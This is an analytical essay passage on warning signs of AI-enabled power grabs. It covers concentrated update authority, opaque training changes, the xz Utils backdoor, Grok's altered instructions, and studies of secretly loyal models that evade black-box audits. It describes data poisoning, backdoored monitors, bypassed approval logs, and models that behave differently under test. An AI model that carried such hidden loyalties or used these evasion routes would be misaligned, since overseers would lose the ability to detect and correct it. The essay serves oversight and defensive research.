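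This was not a power grab, and no person ordered it. But 700 participants left a long written record of their cooperation, and the company running them identified them only after the victim had gone public. Coup datasets and V-Dem's surveys don't cover records of this kind.

Hadshar expects outsiders to have trouble finding out even simpler things, such as who has the best models, who has the most computing power and what deals powerful organisations are making in private. She also doubts that observers will easily distinguish the usual collusion between business and government from something that could permanently deprive them of power. Sania and colleagues show that political researchers can collect some technical and commercial evidence, but their evidence was thinnest on design and testing, where a secret loyalty would originate.

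Neither field currently collects these records, but that could change. V-Dem could ask its experts who is able to alter the AI systems their government uses, but they could answer only if somebody gave them access to the relevant records.

### Earlier plotters also kept secrets

Secrecy is not new, so one might ask why hidden preparation through AI should be any harder to detect than an old-fashioned conspiracy. The main difference is the number of people who know. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of them has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the plot in any month, independently of the others. With *n* people over *m* months, the chance that the plot stays secret is

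(1 − 0.02)^(n × m)

Fifty plotters would have about a 36 per cent chance of staying hidden for a month and less than one chance in 100,000 of staying hidden for a year. Three plotters would have a 94 per cent chance of lasting a month and a 48 per cent chance of lasting a year. Real plotters choose their recruits carefully, and the risk of exposure varies, but the number of people matters a great deal under any similar assumptions.

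Small plots existed before AI, such as the one behind the 1981 coup in Ghana. But ten soldiers can prepare very little in advance, so they have to bluff during the coup itself. A group of the same size that already controlled the state's AI systems would have much less need to bluff.

### Engineers could talk, and rulers still need enforcers

In that example, even three conspirators have about a 50 percent chance of being exposed within a year, and AI systems still need people to build and maintain them. *The AI Autocrat*, a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Seva Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier, explains why depending on people is a problem for dictators. A dictator usually has to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, because the general who wins wars is also best placed to stage a coup. AI seems to offer a way to avoid this choice, since it can monitor officials or replace them.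 Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian network RT, has said that many of its anchors are not real people. Such anchors can't protest on air, as the television editor Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022.

Gunitsky and Schneier argue that the dictator then comes to depend on a small group of engineers whose work he can't evaluate. They call these engineers digital praetorians, after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes abandoned them for a rival. Without anyone in the palace noticing, the engineers can influence which threats the ruler hears about and whom the police arrest.

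These engineers could witness hidden preparation, which seriously weakens the claim that AI removes the need for recruits. They could also join a plot by making a deal with a challenger, then letting warnings reach the ruler a few hours late or making a recognition system fail at the right moment. They would need few allies in the army for this part of the plan. The signs would be delays and faults in a data feed, which could easily be accidental and which coup researchers have no reason to examine.

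AI also does not remove the need for people who carry out orders. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that autocrats can use AI to see more, but still need enforcers who may shirk, defect or disobey. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* adds that any system for predicting dissent must either flag many harmless people, whose punishment provokes a backlash, or miss some real threats. Both articles concern regimes already in power, but they imply that a group seizing power could not govern afterwards by controlling AI systems alone, at least until machines can do most of the policing. If the group recruited police or soldiers in advance, it would start to produce the ordinary signs of a coup.

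### Erosion researchers do record weakened auditors

One might also object that hidden preparation requires weak oversight, which erosion researchers already look for. Sania and colleagues, for example, include accountability erosion among their six categories. If a group preparing a power grab dismissed inspectors or got its systems legally exempted from review, researchers using the existing lists might well detect the preparation.

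But a group can also leave the auditors in place and outmatch them, as Reeves did in the Project Prometheus story. Hadshar points out that if an army's supplier were far ahead of its competitors, only that supplier's own systems might be capable enough to check its products. The army would have no good reason to trust those systems. Erosion researchers would see an inspectorate with its full legal powers and budget, and would miss the problem unless they knew how its tools compared with the supplier's.

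### Slow capture may matter more

Hadshar also objects more broadly that deliberate power grabs may be the wrong thing to concentrate on. She worries that AI may also gradually make some people rich enough to buy political influence and damage everyone else's ability to understand what is happening. In Qureshi's summary of the interview, Hadshar considers these processes potentially as dangerous as deliberate grabs. She says she is very uncertain which matters most, but if forced to choose, she would worry more about worlds in which powerful people are deliberately trying to take control.

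Hadshar's economic argument relies on a comparison with oil states. Governments that get most of their money from a natural resource tend to represent their citizens badly, perhaps because they don't need their citizens' work or taxes. Norway is a democratic exception, possibly because its institutions were strong before it found oil. But Hadshar estimates that oil provides only about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue, compared with about 70 per cent in the Gulf states. Norway's example may therefore offer little reassurance if AI eventually provides nearly all of a government's revenue.

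Hadshar also thinks a power grab might come only at the end of a long, messy process, by which time the world would look very different. In an invented scenario from her 80,000 Hours article, a company called Apex AI supplies the systems that a powerful government council relies on, and those systems quietly favour Apex. By 2035 the executives of Apex and one other company could seize control of the council, but they don't bother, because they already get the decisions they want. A coup dataset would never record this. Erosion researchers might notice that the elections had stopped mattering, but they would have no single attack on democracy to point to.

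If Hadshar is right, the signs of a hidden grab cover only part of the danger. She acknowledges that an audit for secret loyalties would do little about an economy in which ordinary people have lost their bargaining power. But her objection suggests that the existing lists may miss some kinds of gradual change as well as hidden preparation. Her expectation that outsiders will know little about AI companies also supports the premise about where the traces of that preparation lie.

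### No cases, so no statistical model

There is also a statistical reason why the coup forecasters' method cannot fill the gap. For secret takeovers through AI, every outcome in their data would be zero. A model that always predicted zero would fit such data perfectly, whichever predictors it included, so researchers could not use it to learn which predictors mattered. They could not test it on later data either. The zeros would not prove that nobody has tried, because a group that was still preparing, or had given up unnoticed, would also be recorded as zero.

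Researchers therefore have to reason about what a group would need to do and what evidence each step would leave. The group would need the ability to change a system that others rely on, which might show up as an unexplained concentration of update authority. It would need to conceal the change, so it might resist questions about training. It would benefit if the state could not easily replace the system, so exclusive integration is a warning sign. It would also need to keep a way of using its control when the time came, so privileged access held in reserve is another.

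Reasoning of this kind can go wrong even when researchers have hundreds of cases. Singh found that the record did not fit the plausible idea that coups are like battles. Orbach then found problems with Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter. In the German plot of July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive, and support collapsed once the radio announced that he was. In Japan in 1936, a rebellion lost any chance of success when the emperor, whom even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to suppress it. Singh had not considered these cases because his data began in 1950. Researchers have no recorded AI-enabled power grabs to check their ideas against, so they have to test each sign on older cases in which someone secretly gained control of a system that others trusted.

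## Unexplained concentration of update authority

Update authority is the practical ability to change a deployed AI system. Organisations routinely grant it, and many limit it to a few people for good reasons. The warning sign is that fewer people hold it than before, or one person gains much more of it, without an adequate explanation.

### Ownership, office and administration

The ability to change an AI model can be separate from both ownership and formal office. Someone who owns most of an AI company can dismiss its managers but may have no login that lets him alter a model, while an engineer with no title or shares may be able to replace a ministry's model in an afternoon. A defence minister may have the legal right to order a change to a military AI system, but she needs engineers to make it, and they can refuse, delay or tell others. In the Project Prometheus story, Reeves no longer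 needed people who could resist in these ways once obedient AI had replaced his researchers.

Who has update authority depends on what each person could do alone, not on their job title. Ordinary system administration, such as restarting servers and creating user accounts, doesn't change how an AI system behaves. But an administrator who can write to the storage from which the servers load the model can also replace the model.

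### Five layers

People can change a deployed AI system at several layers, and different people usually control each one. The table shows a typical arrangement, though companies vary.

| Layer | What a change there can do | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Replace the whole model with another | The developer's infrastructure staff, or the customer if it runs its own copy |
| Fine-tuning | Alter the model's habits, skills or loyalties | The developer's researchers, sometimes the customer |
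| System instructions | Change what the model says or refuses to say, often within minutes | The developer's product staff and the customer's programmers |
| Permissions | Let the system read more files, send messages, spend money or operate equipment | The customer's IT administrators |
| Approval system | Change who must agree to any of the above, or what the log records | Security administrators and senior executives |

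Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It produces new weights, which someone must then deploy. Davidson and colleagues point out that technical staff constantly fine-tune models for research, and that any such run could produce a model that breaks its developer's rules. Many employees may therefore be able to make an altered model, while far fewer can deploy it.

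The approval system deserves the most attention because it governs the other layers. Someone who controls it can gain access to the weights, use that access and then give it up.

### Who could tamper, and at which stage

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, match possible culprits to the stages of AI development at which they could act. Outsiders can interfere at the earliest stage, the collection of training data, because developers gather much of their text from the public internet. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users get past the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne also cite Anthropic researchers' finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off)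 in models of very different sizes.

Planting text on the internet for a developer to train on gives an outsider influence over a model but hardly any authority over it. The outsider can't be sure that the text will pass the developer's filters, enter the training run or have the intended effect. Fine-tuning offers more control, but its data come mostly from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access. An insider can also study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check fine-tuning data less strictly than text from the internet because they expect attacks to come from outside.

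After training, an attacker can replace the approved weights with those of a model prepared elsewhere. The attacker can also change the system instructions, for example to insert the trigger for a backdoor already in the model. The two changes may require different people, and neither would look alarming on its own.

Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers and rate employees as moderately likely. They single out executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might expose them. They also warn about junior engineers, who handle the data and weights directly and attract less notice, and about AI systems that might one day tamper with the training of their successors. Davidson and colleagues see the leaders of AI projects as the greatest danger. The rankings differ partly because the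 reports address different questions. Foreign states have the most reasons to sabotage another country's AI, but a project's leaders are better placed to use it to take over their own country. Both rankings are judgements, since neither report has a set of known attacks to draw on.

### The quorum

The quorum is the smallest number of people who can together make a given change, counting every bypass. If an organisation has several routes for making the change, and route *i* needs *nᵢ* people, then

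quorum = min(n₁, n₂, …, nₖ)

Suppose a company supplies an AI adviser to a ministry. Changes to the adviser's instructions normally need approval from an engineer, a safety reviewer and a ministry official. At night, the engineer on call can publish an urgent change alone, and the others read the log the next morning. The real quorum is therefore one, because the night procedure requires the fewest people.

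The log still restrains the on-call engineer, because everyone will know by morning what he did. But if one administrator controls both the on-call rota and the log, she can put herself on call, publish a change, delete the log entry and take herself off the rota again. If someone else kept the log, hiding the change would take at least two people.

A system can require more people to make a change without leaving a trace than to make the change at all. The larger number matters more for hidden preparation, because a group that intends to wait for months needs its change to stay unnoticed.

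Counting approvers can also make a system look safer than it is. Three approvers who owe their jobs to the same director may sign whatever he sends them. Any of them could still refuse or tell someone, so they are a better check than one approver, but a much weaker one than three independent approvers. AI reviewers that one person can instruct do not increase the number of people who must agree. Davidson and colleagues propose that different human teams control different stages of development even after AI can do all the work. They concede that two people might still conspire, one to write the code for a secret loyalty and the other to approve it.

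### Two years of trust in xz Utils

The best-documented case of someone quietly acquiring update authority involves xz Utils, a free set of file-compression tools. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 software packages used it in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of the Linux operating system. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it since 2009.

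In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), two other correspondents complained about slow progress between April and June 2022 and urged Collin to hand the project over. Collin answered that xz was an unpaid hobby, that his health limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". The complainers' email addresses appeared almost nowhere else on the internet, so the complainers were probably invented to pressure him.

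By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the project's code directly. In March 2023 Jia Tan built and published a release, then redirected the bug reports from Google's automated testing service to their own address. In July they switched off the testing of a feature that the attack would later exploit. In January 2024 they moved the project's website to a page they controlled. They added the malicious code only in late February. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports that the "escalation of control" took about two years and planting the backdoor about two months.

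The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's computers without logging in. Jia Tan hid it in files that looked like test data. The instructions for activating it were in the package that Jia Tan built for distribution but not in the public code, where other programmers might have read them. The backdoor reached test releases of two versions of Linux, Debian and Fedora. In late March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and traced the problem to the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, call the discovery lucky and know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

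Before Jia Tan arrived, Collin could publish a release alone, and afterwards either of them could. The quorum, the smallest number of people needed to publish, stayed at one, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem. By a simple count, authority had even become less concentrated. The important change was that a newcomer had gained control of several channels, including those outsiders would use to report a fault. Anyone watching for this sign therefore needs to record who holds authority and at how many points, as well as the quorum.

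Even with that record, an observer in 2023 might have seen nothing wrong. Przymus and Durieux found that only eight of the attacker's contributions contained malicious code, and that most of the rest were documentation and translations. They doubt that anyone can easily distinguish this pattern from the work of a keen and skilled volunteer. A maintainer who suspects every helpful newcomer will drive volunteers away. Most of Jia Tan's honest-looking work is still in the source code, according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025).

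Volunteers developed xz in public, so researchers could reconstruct the takeover from old emails and dated changes to the code. The equivalent records at an AI company are private, so a similar takeover there would also be harder for outsiders to reconstruct.

### Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how it discussed attacks on white farmers when a user asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary. Users noticed at once. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

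xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday it announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system instructions at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time. The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. The statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, admitted that someone had got around xAI's review process for such changes.

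xAI did not name a culprit. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* guessed that Musk was behind the change, but conceded that it had no proof and that employees might have acted to please him. Outsiders could not determine who was responsible, because only xAI held the records.

Three months earlier, in February, an employee had made a similar change, adding an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, according to Fortune (2025). Users could read Grok's instructions at the time, and xAI removed the line after they pointed it out. By the company's own account, one person was enough to make that change. In May xAI had a review process, but nobody outside the company knows how many people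 it took to get around it.

xAI promised three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's system instructions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on each change. It would add checks so that employees could not alter the instructions without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Among the instructions that readers could then see was one telling Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, as Newsday reported.

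Publishing the instructions helps, but it reveals nothing about the weights or the fine-tuning, and readers have to trust that the running system uses the published text. The statement also didn't say who could change or suspend the new checks, and the quorum depends on who has that power.

Both changes took effect immediately and were crude enough for ordinary users to spot, and neither was hidden preparation for anything. But they show that even at a company with a review process, changing a system can take fewer people than the company believes.

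### How far one update channel reaches

An accident in 2024 showed how much disruption a single update channel can cause. On 19 July, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for signs of attack. Windows machines that installed it crashed, and many had to be repaired by hand before they would restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but airlines, hospitals and banks relied on them, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

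Many customers whose machines crashed could delay new versions of the Falcon software, but not the frequent small updates that described new threats. One of these small updates caused the crash. A customer who had asked "Can we hold back updates?" could have received a truthful yes and still had no protection against that kind of update.

A delay before an update reaches most users gives others time to find tampering. The backdoored xz went first to test versions of Linux, which gave Freund about a month to find the backdoor before it reached the stable versions that most organisations run. CrowdStrike's update went to its customers' machines almost at once. An AI system that a company runs on its own servers is closer to the CrowdStrike case, because the company can change the model or its instructions for every user in one step. Leaving control of updates to a few people is therefore much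 more worrying for a system that an army or a tax office depends on than for one that recommends films.

### What "unexplained" requires

Authority over AI systems is often concentrated in fewer people for reasons unrelated to seizing power. The clearest cases of unexplained concentration lack a stated purpose, a time limit, and a record that the group holding authority can't edit and someone outside it can check.

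A stated purpose is the weakest evidence of the three, because anyone can invent one and an attacker can exploit an honest one. Collin truthfully said in public that he was sharing control of xz because he was overworked, so a rule that cleared every concentration with a stated purpose would have cleared that one. A time limit is slightly better evidence, since anyone can see whether the authority lapses on the agreed date or its holder keeps renewing it. An independent record is the hardest of the three to fake, but it has to cover what users receive. The public record of xz's code was good, but it did not cover the package that Jia Tan actually distributed.

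The need for speed is probably the most common innocent explanation for concentrated update authority. Companies racing competitors dislike waiting for several people to approve an update, and a security firm has to respond to new attacks within hours. If speed is the reason, people should use the fast route roughly as often as urgent problems arise, and somebody should review the changes afterwards. Speed would not explain forty emergency changes in a month with two emergencies, though the cause might still be innocent, such as staff using the fast route to avoid the work of normal approval.

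Secrecy is harder to judge because good security can concentrate authority. Banerjee and Aarne recommend separating the teams that build a developer's data filters, so that no single insider understands them all. They acknowledge that this leaves power with the few researchers who know the filtering process. A military project has even better reasons to limit the number of insiders. The need for secrecy is a reason not to tell the public, but it does not explain why a project would refuse to brief a cleared judge, inspector or legislator.

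Incident response also justifies giving one person wide powers temporarily. Whoever removed the line that an employee added to Grok's instructions in February needed much the same access as that employee. A genuine incident has a date and an end, and other people remember it. It does not explain why one engineer still holds emergency powers six months after the fault was fixed.

A small organisation may leave updates to one person because it lacks staff. Offering a second approver for free can test this explanation, since an overworked person has good reason to accept and a refusal would be hard to explain. Lasse Collin, the maintainer of XZ Utils, did accept help, but his helper was the attacker. The offer is therefore a useful test only if someone picked by neither the current holder nor the volunteer chooses the new approver.

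## Opacity about training changes

Someone who alters an AI system to prepare a secret power grab has to hide the change. A training change is any alteration of the data, objectives, instructions or procedures that shape a model. Opacity about these changes becomes a warning sign when people entitled to know what changed, why, and who approved it can't find out, especially if they previously could.

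Suppose a company retrains the AI adviser it supplies to a tax authority. A good explanation would be that the company added 12,000 examples of corporate returns because the adviser kept misreading them, that the head of model quality approved the change on 3 March, and that the examples are available for inspection. "Routine maintenance" would leave out what changed, why, who approved it and whether the examples can be inspected.

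### Secrecy towards rivals and secrecy towards overseers

AI companies normally hide their methods from competitors, hackers and foreign governments, so this secrecy is very weak evidence that anyone is preparing a power grab. A plotter has a particular reason to hide training changes from the developer's own staff, its auditors and the government, because they could stop him.

Banerjee and Aarne use a distinction from information security between confidentiality, which means that outsiders can't see a system's secrets, and integrity, which means that nobody has altered the system secretly or without permission. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for integrity and doubt that market incentives will produce one. So a company may guard its secrets very well and still be unable to show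 that nobody has tampered with its models. The two recommend, among other defences, auditable records of which data went into a model and where the data came from.

Good security sometimes requires secrecy inside a company too. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, suggests that developers may need to divide up knowledge of their data filters and hide some details of their audits from staff. An engineer's lack of access to those details is therefore no reason for suspicion. The arrangement becomes worrying if nobody independent of the training team can see the whole record.

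Auditors may also get only part of what they ask for. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic as the most extensive independent assessment so far. It reports that most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and that a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. The redactions matter less if METR's assessors saw the evidence and it was withheld only from the public. The dropped check is closer to the warning sign, though the cause may have been a lack of time.

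### What developers normally disclose

An observer needs to know how much AI companies usually reveal before treating silence as suspicious. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure about their main models. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

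Several indicators cover whether a company discloses every stage of a model's development, the objective of each stage, a log of changes, and enough about the training data for outsiders to replicate it. Companies disclosed less about training data than about most other topics. No indicator covers who approved a particular change.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Some companies did withdraw information they had previously published. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores also depend partly on effort, since companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher.

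Many companies with no known plot disclose little to the public, so low disclosure is only weak evidence that a developer is dangerous. A drop in what a company tells its own auditors would be better evidence, but the index covers only public information.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

A case at xAI, one of the two lowest scorers, shows how little outsiders can learn about a model's training even after they catch it behaving strangely. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering* (2025) reports that the model sometimes searched online for Musk's position before giving an opinion. Users noticed within days. In *Grok* (2025), the computer scientist Simon Willison reports that the first time he asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it searched X for Musk's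 posts on the subject.

xAI explained itself on 15 July, in a statement that Willison reproduced. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system instructions and published the details. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company also admitted that the model had sometimes given problematic answers. It said that a fix to the underlying model was in the works, and The Decoder found no official instruction telling Grok to follow Musk.

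xAI said what it had changed in the system instructions and why, but outsiders couldn't tell which part of the model's training had produced the habit, what the promised fix would alter, or who would approve it. By xAI's account, nobody intended the behaviour, so it was not a secret loyalty, which someone has to cause deliberately. That account is plausible, but a company that had planted the preference could have published the same statement, and only training records could have shown whether the preference was planted.

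The users were also lucky that they could see Grok looking up Musk's views. If it had learned those views during training, it would not have needed to search. Its answers would have looked like ordinary opinions, and proving where they came from would have been much harder.

### A measure of explained changes

An overseer with access to a developer's records could track the share of training changes that come with proper answers:

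share explained = changes with a stated purpose, a named approver and a reproducible record / all training changes in the period

A purpose counts only if someone could later check whether the change achieved it. The approver has to be someone other than the person who made the change. A reproducible record contains the data, code and settings a second team would need to repeat the change and get a model that behaves the same way. Repeating a full frontier training run would cost too much, so in practice inspectors would repeat a sample of the smaller changes.

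Here are invented figures for a supplier to a government ministry:

| Quarter | Training changes | Stated purpose | Named approver | Reproducible record | All three | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39 | 38 | 37 | 36 | 90% |
| 2 | 50 | 48 | 47 | 45 | 44 | 88% |
| 3 | 60 | 57 | 46 | 54 | 42 | 70% |

The fall in the third quarter comes mostly from missing approvers. Suppose 11 of the 14 unapproved changes came from the team that adapts the model for the ministry, and the company explains that the team's reviewer resigned in July, which the inspector can easily check. If the share recovers once a new reviewer starts, the explanation was probably true. If the post stays empty, or the company fills in the missing names months later, the inspector has reason to look closely at those 11 changes.

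The measure has a serious weakness: a plotter may need only one secret change, and a company that explained 59 of 60 changes would still score 98 per cent. Inspectors should therefore examine each unexplained change, giving most attention to those that reach many users or come shortly before a release. The overall score is mainly useful for seeing whether the company's habits are getting worse.

The other weakness is that a developer who leaves a change out of the log also leaves it out of the total, so the inspector needs a second count from another source. One option is to count the model files by their digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the ministry's servers received five model files with different fingerprints and the log shows four releases, the fifth needs an explanation, even if the percentage looks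 good. Fingerprints wouldn't reveal changes made before the developer produced the file. To check for those, an inspector could compare the computing time spent on training with the time used by the logged runs.

A recorded human approval can also involve very little review. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them. Humans still make the most consequential decisions at AI companies, such as whether to release a model, but Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start delegating some of these decisions to AI soon. They propose adding deliberately flawed proposals to the approval queue and counting how many the human approvers reject. American airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays. Pistillo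 and colleagues also want each company to list the decisions that only humans may make and to report any that an AI agent made anyway.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Records would matter much less if auditors could find a hidden loyalty by questioning the finished model. Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger tested this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, using altered versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each version behaved like a normal assistant unless a user held extreme views that would benefit a particular politician, in which case it encouraged the user to act on them.

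The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. They used five techniques, such as asking directly about loyalties or starting the model's answer and letting it continue. They made 30 attempts for every combination of model, technique and level of knowledge. A program called Petri also ran 20 longer audits of each model at each level.

| What the auditor knew | Attempts that exposed the loyalty |
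|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | None |
| Models can have secret loyalties | None |
| Also what activates this loyalty | None |
| Who benefits, but not what activates it | 0 to 17%, depending on model and technique |
| Both who benefits and what activates it | 40 to 50% of Petri's audits |

With only 30 attempts, a technique that works one time in ten could fail every time. But at the three lowest levels, all five techniques failed every attempt on all three model sizes, a total of 1,350 failures. Petri's audits at those levels didn't expose the loyalty either. The success rate at the highest level is less impressive than it looks, because unaltered models also gave Petri loyal-looking answers, including in 70 per cent of its audits of the smallest model.

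Knowing the beneficiary helped more than a success rate of around 10 per cent suggests. The five techniques never produced a confirmed hit on an unaltered model, so even one hit would be evidence that a model had been altered. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, 30 attempts would produce at least one hit about 96 per cent of the time. Lamerton and Roger also tested models trained on the harmful examples mixed into a larger amount of ordinary data. No technique succeeded more than once in 30 attempts on those models, and most never succeeded.

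The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations from each dataset from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight came from the harmful set, five of the seven with the top rating were harmful. At one in sixteen it was three of five, and at one in thirty-two, one of three. These counts are tiny, and the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the harmful conversations in each sample, but finding one is enough to start an investigation.

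Sampling works only while harmful examples are fairly common. If a fraction *f* of the data is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* examples contains at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one in thirty-two training examples is poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If one in ten thousand is poisoned, the chance is about 1 per cent, so a monitor would have to read nearly all the data, which is possible only if the developer kept it all. Lamerton and Roger add that a more sophisticated attacker could write training data that looks innocent. A record of who produced the data, and with which model, might then be the only remaining clue.

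These were small models by current standards, and techniques that examine a model's inner workings may do better than conversation. But larger models are not clearly easier to test. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's normal models from "Hacker-Opus", a model given deliberately harmful training. They add that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them.

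Forethought's note, from January 2026, describes three levels of protection. At the strongest, a company prevents anyone from swapping the model that users receive, audits the finished model and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. At the middle level it takes the first two measures but keeps no such record, and at the weakest it only audits the model. The note suggests that the leading companies are probably at the weakest level but offers no evidence about their practices. It also says that conversational audits could probably catch a secret loyalty at the time. Lamerton and Roger's results make that harder to believe, at least for loyalties that activate as rarely as the ones in their study.

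### What defenders gain from a specific beneficiary

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) describes secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from responding to a single trigger, such as a password, to looking for opportunities in every conversation. Action breadth ranges from one fixed act to whatever the model judges most useful to its principal, the person or organisation it secretly serves. A model that inserts one particular security flaw when it sees a password is narrow on both dimensions, while Reeves's systems in the Project Prometheus story are broad on both. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the same researchers, treats as an open question whether anyone can build the broad kind with current methods.

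Kwon and colleagues think the threat can be addressed because every secret loyalty has a principal, the person or group the model secretly serves. Testers can put a model in situations where a particular person's interests are at stake, then repeat the test with other people's names and compare the results. When an AI system has developed bad goals by accident, testers don't know what to look for, because those goals could be almost anything. Researchers can also examine a model's inner workings for signs that it gives one person special status, though they may struggle to distinguish this from ordinary knowledge of a famous name.

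Their summary also finds weaknesses in every existing defence. For example, an attacker who can alter a model's training may also be able to alter the AI system that monitors the model. In one experiment, 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in such a monitor. Changes to a monitor's training therefore belong in the same log as changes to the model.

Dave Banerjee, co-author of *AI Integrity*, makes the stronger claim in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) that defending against secret loyalties is strictly easier than defending against accidental misalignment, where an AI's goals go wrong without anyone intending it. He gives five reasons, with caveats on most of them.

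One estimate puts the number of high-priority principals, the people an AI might be secretly loyal to, at roughly 25, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies. Including technical insiders raises the number to between 500 and 2,000. Auditors could test for loyalty to each principal, but Lamerton and Roger point out that they must also guess what activates it. With 25 names, 100 possible conditions and 20 audits for each pair, they would need 50,000 audits. The list could also omit the right name. Before the xz attack, nobody would have listed Jia Tan, the pseudonymous contributor behind it.

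Banerjee also expects attackers to leave a record of their instructions, because they would probably give the technical work to an automated AI researcher and would have to explain it in fairly plain language. Defenders could then monitor what people write to the AI, which is easier than monitoring the AI itself. This works only if the logs include everyone, and Banerjee thinks senior executives can bypass monitoring.

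Banerjee's other reasons concern what defenders can do once they suspect something. He says they might be able to repeat the attacker's method on their own model to learn what traces it leaves. A government could also have several companies' models check one another, since one plotter is unlikely to have reached them all. But he thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, leaving no comparable model to check its own. Finally, a company that learns an employee gave a model a secret loyalty can dismiss that person and retrain the model with more confidence than if the misalignment were accidental, since accidental misalignment may return. This works less well against foreign intelligence services, which are hard to prosecute or shut out.

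Banerjee's case is convincing for a junior employee acting alone. It is weaker for the head of a company, who might be able to edit the logs, choose the auditors and decide whose models the company tests. Accidental misalignment has no such person helping to hide it, so "strictly easier" goes too far. Banerjee says he worries most about company leaders and states, but his five advantages help least against them. The agreement between these works is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Banerjee, Lamerton, Roger, Davidson and Pistillo all co-wrote Kwon's paper.

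### When the sign would appear

Banerjee thinks an attacker will probably wait until AI can automate AI research. A planted loyalty brings little power before then, but afterwards it could spread from one model to the next, as in the Project Prometheus story. He mentions two other thresholds, superhuman persuasion and control of physical machines such as robots, but expects automated research to come first. In its note, Forethought similarly expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic when AI matches human experts at AI research.

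If they are right, an observer who finds no unexplained training changes today has learned little about whether anyone at the company is planning a power grab. The sign would appear late and develop quickly, when AI systems are making far more changes and fewer people are reading them. The share of explained changes might then fall at every company, including honest ones. Overseers would need several years of earlier figures to recognise an unusual fall, so they have to start collecting them before the sign appears.

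Someone planning to train a model secretly would benefit from poor records. The plotter might oppose a tamper-proof log, exempt one team from it, or let an auditor's contract lapse. These decisions could be visible years before any secret training. They are weak evidence of a plot, because managers also make them just to save money or time, but an overseer can ask for the reasons while there is still time to reverse the decisions.

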